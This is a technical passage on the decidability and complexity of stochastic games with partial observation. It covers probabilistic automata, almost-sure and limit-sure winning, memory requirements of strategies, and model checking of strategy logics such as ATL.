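Suppose player 2 has no choices and player 1 receives no signals. With full observation, this would be a Markov decision process, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. A blind player can only fix a sequence of actions in advance. The game is then a probabilistic automaton, a model Rabin introduced in 1963, whose letters are the player's actions. The automaton reads a word $w$ letter by letter, moves at random between finitely many states, and accepts $w$ with some probability $A(w)$. An extra action *stop* leads from accepting states to the target and from all others to a permanent loss. Randomising between words does not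 help, because it achieves only the average of their probabilities.

No algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability at least 1/4. Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, gives a short proof based on Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. In that problem, each letter stands for a pair of binary strings, and the question is whether some non-empty word produces the same string on both sides. For example, if $u$ stands for (0, 01) and $v$ for (11, 1), the word $uv$ produces 011 on both sides.

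The reduction has three steps:

1. An automaton can turn a binary string into a probability. It tosses a coin at each digit. On heads, it accepts for good if the digit is 1 and rejects for good if it is 0. On tails, it moves on. It therefore accepts 011 with probability 0.011 in binary, which is 3/8.
2. Let $x$ and $y$ be the numbers for the two strings that $w$ produces. A coin toss at the start decides whether the automaton accepts with probability $x$ or $1-y$. Then $A(w)=\frac12x+\frac12(1-y)$, which is 1/2 exactly when $x=y$.
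3. A larger automaton runs two independent copies and accepts if the first accepts and the second rejects. This has probability $A(w)(1-A(w))$, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only when $A(w)=1/2$.

| Word | Strings | $A(w)$ | $A(w)(1-A(w))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0 and 01 | 3/8 | 15/64 |
| $v$ | 11 and 1 | 5/8 | 15/64 |
| $uv$ | 011 and 011 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

An algorithm for the threshold 1/4 would therefore solve Post's problem. (Strings that differ only in zeros at the end give the same number, but a small change to the construction prevents this.)

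No algorithm can approximate the value either. Fijalkow shows this with a game for a blind player, built from another undecidable problem, whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. In each round, a hidden coin toss puts the play on the left or on the right, and the player then enters a word $w$ several times. The play stays on the left only if the automaton accepts every time, and on the right only if it rejects every time. Otherwise the round is void. When the player ends the round, the player wins if the play is on the left, loses if it is on the right, and starts again if the round is void.

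If the automaton accepts $w$ with probability $A(w)=0.6$ and the player enters $w$ 20 times per round, a win is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, times as likely as a loss. The player needs about 55,000 rounds on average to reach either outcome. Entering $w$ more times per round raises this ratio without limit, so the value is 1. If the automaton accepts no word with probability above 1/2, a win is never more likely than a loss, and the value is at most 1/2. No algorithm can tell these two cases apart, so limit-sure winning is undecidable. With full observation, Asadi and Chatterjee showed that approximate values have short certificates.

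Some classes of games avoid this problem. A 2026 paper on approximating the uniform value gives an algorithm for games with hidden states and long-run payoffs that satisfy a Doeblin condition. This requires that, after enough time, the players' probabilistic estimates of the state always have some fixed chance of returning close to one of finitely many estimates. Without such a condition, the value may not exist.

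### Almost-sure winning stays decidable

Bertrand and colleagues prove that exactly one of three things is true of each initial distribution in a reachability game with signals:

- player 1 wins almost surely,
- player 2 wins surely, or
- both players can win positively.

The one-round version of MatchBit is an example of the third case. The 2009 version of this work, *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals*, adds that in a Büchi game, either player 1 wins almost surely or player 2 wins the complementary co-Büchi objective with positive probability.

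The algorithms replace states with beliefs. A player's belief is the set of states that are possible given the signals so far. If player 2 has belief $L$ and receives signal $d$, which records action $b$, the new belief is

$$\{t:\ \delta(s,a,b)(t,c,d)>0\ \text{for some } s\in L \text{ and some } a, c\}.$$

We can decide whether player 2 can surely avoid the target by running the safety algorithm on beliefs. We start with all sets of non-target states and keep removing any set from which every action of player 2 may produce a signal that leads to a belief outside the collection. Player 2 wins surely from the beliefs that remain, and player 1 wins with positive probability from all others by choosing uniformly among all actions. A game with $n$ states has up to $2^n$ beliefs, so the algorithm takes exponential time.

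To decide whether player 1 can win almost surely, the computation uses pessimistic beliefs, which are formed as if the play has not yet reached the target. Player 1 may not notice reaching the target, but only needs to plan for not having reached it. The computation keeps a list of beliefs that player 1 must avoid. Each pass restricts player 1 to actions that cannot lead to a listed belief, then adds every belief containing a state from which player 2 could, under this restriction, keep the play away from the target for certain. When a pass adds no beliefs, player 1 can choose uniformly at random among the permitted actions. The play then reaches the target within some fixed number of rounds with probability at least 1/2, whatever player 2 does, and so eventually reaches it with probability 1.

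From a belief on the list, player 2 wins with positive probability by guessing. Player 2 chooses actions at random, and in each round secretly decides at random whether to guess the state and player 1's belief. After guessing, player 2 switches permanently to a strategy that would work if the guess were right, which is enough because the guess only has to be right with positive probability. In Skirmish, this amounts to player 2's secret coin, which takes only two memory contents to remember.

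After the switch, player 2 must keep track of what player 1 might believe, but cannot see player 1's signals. Player 2's memory therefore holds a set of pairs, each made up of a state and a belief of player 1. In a game with five states, there are 80 such pairs and $2^{80}$ sets of them.

| Winning strategy in a reachability game | Memory it needs | Time to decide whether it exists |
|---|---|---|
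| Player 1, positively | none | exponential |
| Player 2, surely | exponential | exponential |
| Player 1, almost surely | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Player 2, positively | doubly exponential | doubly exponential |

The 2009 version proves matching lower bounds and gives faster algorithms for some games in which one player is better informed than the other. Gripon and Serre (2009), in *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information*, independently found that deciding whether a player can win almost surely takes doubly exponential time for reachability and Büchi objectives. They show that if player 1 can win a reachability game almost surely, player 1 can do so with one of finitely many strategies, each of which picks uniformly from a fixed set of actions for each belief.

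### Which questions are undecidable?

*A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2013) collects the known results. The table covers games in which both players see only part of the play, may randomise, and remember their own actions. EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME are the classes of problems solvable in exponential and doubly exponential time, and the problems in the table are among the hardest in these classes. The last column follows from the determinacy results and the survey's remarks on positive winning.

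| Player 1's objective | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME |
| Reachability | EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME | undecidable | EXPTIME |
| Büchi | EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME | undecidable | undecidable |
| co-Büchi | EXPTIME | undecidable | undecidable | 2EXPTIME |
| Parity | EXPTIME | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is undecidable for all five objectives, even safety.

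If player 2 sees everything, the complexity of deciding whether player 1 can win almost surely drops to EXPTIME for reachability and Büchi objectives. Player 2's information makes no difference to sure winning, because player 2 can spoil a deterministic strategy with a single play that player 1 loses, and can produce that play by following a fixed sequence of actions.

The proof that positive Büchi is undecidable uses Fijalkow's games, whose value is either 1 or at most 1/2. Let a blind player attempt such a game repeatedly, pressing *end* after each attempt. A successful attempt counts as a visit to the Büchi set, and a failed one loses forever. If the value is 1, the player can make attempt $i$ fail with probability at most $2^{-i-1}$. These bounds add up to 1/2, so all the attempts succeed with probability at least 1/2. If the value is at most 1/2, the first $k$ attempts all succeed with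 probability at most $2^{-k}$, so the player wins with probability 0. An algorithm for positive Büchi winning would therefore tell the two cases apart, which no algorithm can do.

A similar game deals with almost-sure co-Büchi. After a failed attempt, the play visits a forbidden state and the player continues. If the value is 1, the player can make the failures stop with probability 1. If it is at most 1/2, infinitely many attempts lead to infinitely many failures. The player could avoid this by making only finitely many attempts, so a hidden coin chooses between two tests at the start. In the first, the player passes if the failures eventually stop. In the second, the play waits in a forbidden state, and each press of *end* releases it for good with probability 1/2, so the player passes with probability 1 only by pressing *end* infinitely often. Because the coin is hidden, the player has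 to prepare for both tests.

In both games, the answer depends on whether the risks can shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and that depends on the exact transition probabilities. For almost-sure Büchi, player 1 needs only some fixed chance of another visit from every belief, so the answer depends only on which transitions are possible. Positive co-Büchi is decidable because it is the opponent's goal in almost-sure Büchi games. In repeated Skirmish, player 1 also needs shrinking risks but can see the state, and the marks show whether the risks can shrink. A blind player may need longer and longer words, and no algorithm can decide whether suitable ones exist.

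Chatterjee and colleagues credit these undecidability results to a 2008 paper by Baier, Bertrand and Größer, who used automata on infinite words.

### Does a player remember what they did?

Hidden information can make randomising necessary even when players take turns, as in the turn-based version of MatchBit.

Whether players see the outcomes of their own random choices then also matters. Suppose that after a mismatch in MatchBit, player 1 must repeat the bit just chosen to play another round, and otherwise loses. If player 1 can see that bit, tossing a coin each round and repeating the result after a mismatch wins almost surely. If not, player 1 cannot win almost surely, because tossing a coin sometimes leads to repeating the wrong bit, and never randomising means never matching. Player 1 can still win limit-surely by choosing 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, and always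 repeating 0.

For almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives, suppose player 1 uses a randomised strategy but cannot see the actions it selects. Deciding whether player 1 can win this way and deciding whether player 1 can win with a deterministic strategy reduce to each other in polynomial time. For both kinds of strategy, remembering only the current belief is no longer enough. If player 2 sees everything, exponential memory suffices and the problem remains EXPTIME-complete. If neither player sees everything, Chatterjee and Doyen found in *Partial Observation Stochastic Games* that player 1 may need memory that grows faster than any tower of exponentials $2^{2^{\cdots^{n}}}$ of fixed height. The survey lists the exact complexity of that case as open.

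This distinction caused an error in Gripon and Serre's original paper, which claimed a doubly exponential algorithm for players who do not observe their own actions. Chatterjee and Doyen pointed out the mistake, and the corrected version assumes that players do observe their own actions.

### Limiting the players' memory

The undecidability proofs for Büchi and co-Büchi objectives rely on words that keep getting longer, which a player with finite memory cannot produce. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) covers parity games in which player 2 sees everything. It shows that deciding whether player 1 has a finite-memory strategy that wins almost surely, or one that wins with positive probability, is EXPTIME-complete, and that exponential memory is enough for these strategies.

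The threshold question is decidable if we fix a bound $b$ on the number of memory contents. A strategy is then a list of probabilities of known length, so we can write the question as a sentence about real numbers, which an algorithm can decide. Requiring only that memory be finite is not enough, because a player can store any word that solves Post's correspondence problem in finite memory, but nobody knows in advance how long that word might be.

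*Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (2024), by Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, shows that approximating the value is NP-hard even for memoryless strategies in single-player reachability games.

A simple game shows one source of difficulty. Take a logical formula with $m$ clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its few variables has the truth value the clause specifies for it. The game picks a clause at random, and the player gives truth values for its variables one at a time, seeing only the name of the current variable. The player wins if the answers satisfy the clause. A memoryless player cannot adapt an answer to the clause. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the player can win with probability 1. Otherwise the player wins with probability at most $1-1/m$, because every assignment fails at least one clause and randomising only averages over assignments.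 Approximating the value closely enough therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard. If player 2 gives the answers instead, deciding whether player 1's value is high is coNP-hard.

Bose and colleagues give algorithms for two-player games that look for a strategy with at most $b$ memory contents that comes within $\varepsilon$ of a given guarantee against all opponents with the same memory limit. The algorithms run in nondeterministic polynomial time with an NP oracle. They guess strategies with floating-point probabilities and approximate the outcome by removing states from the resulting Markov chain.

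### Logics about strategies

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what groups of players can achieve. The formula $\langle\!\langle C\rangle\!\rangle\Box\varphi$ means that the coalition $C$ can keep $\varphi$ true forever, whatever the other players do. Such formulas can be nested. With full observation, checking an ATL formula on a concurrent game is decidable. We start with the innermost formulas, mark the states where they hold, and work outwards. Each step requires only computing the sure-winning states of a safety or reachability game, or checking a single round.

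If players see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen, model checking ATL is undecidable. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) proves this by simulating Turing machines. Sure winning is decidable in two-player games with signals, but a coalition may contain teammates who see different things and cannot share what they know. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) shows that model checking ATL\*, a more expressive version of the logic, is decidable on any class of games where an algorithm can decide whether such a coalition can win, provided that changing a game's starting point keeps it in the class.

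Teammates who see every state may still lack a shared source of randomness. Suppose two teammates and an opponent each pick a bit. The team wins if all three bits agree, loses if the teammates disagree, and plays again otherwise. With a shared coin, the teammates always agree and win almost surely. If each tosses a separate fair coin, they win with probability 1/3. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) studies a logic that can express sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning, with or without shared randomness. Checking its formulas is complete for $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can solve. Polynomial time is enough if teammates always share their randomness, because they then act as one player.

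An earlier paper claimed that checking formulas of probabilistic ATL, which can set numerical bounds on the probability of winning, is in NP and coNP. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (2026) points out that the proof translates temporal-logic objectives into parity objectives, a step that can take more than polynomial time. Whether the problem is decidable when players may use any strategy remains open, even with full observation.

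A formula such as "the coalition can win with probability above 0.9" requires one strategy that achieves more than 0.9 against every opponent. Because of hyperoptimal strategies, knowing the value is not always enough to tell whether such a strategy exists. According to *Beyond Optimality*, a decision procedure for the whole logic must be able to decide this, but the problem is still open beyond special cases such as safety games and absorbing games.
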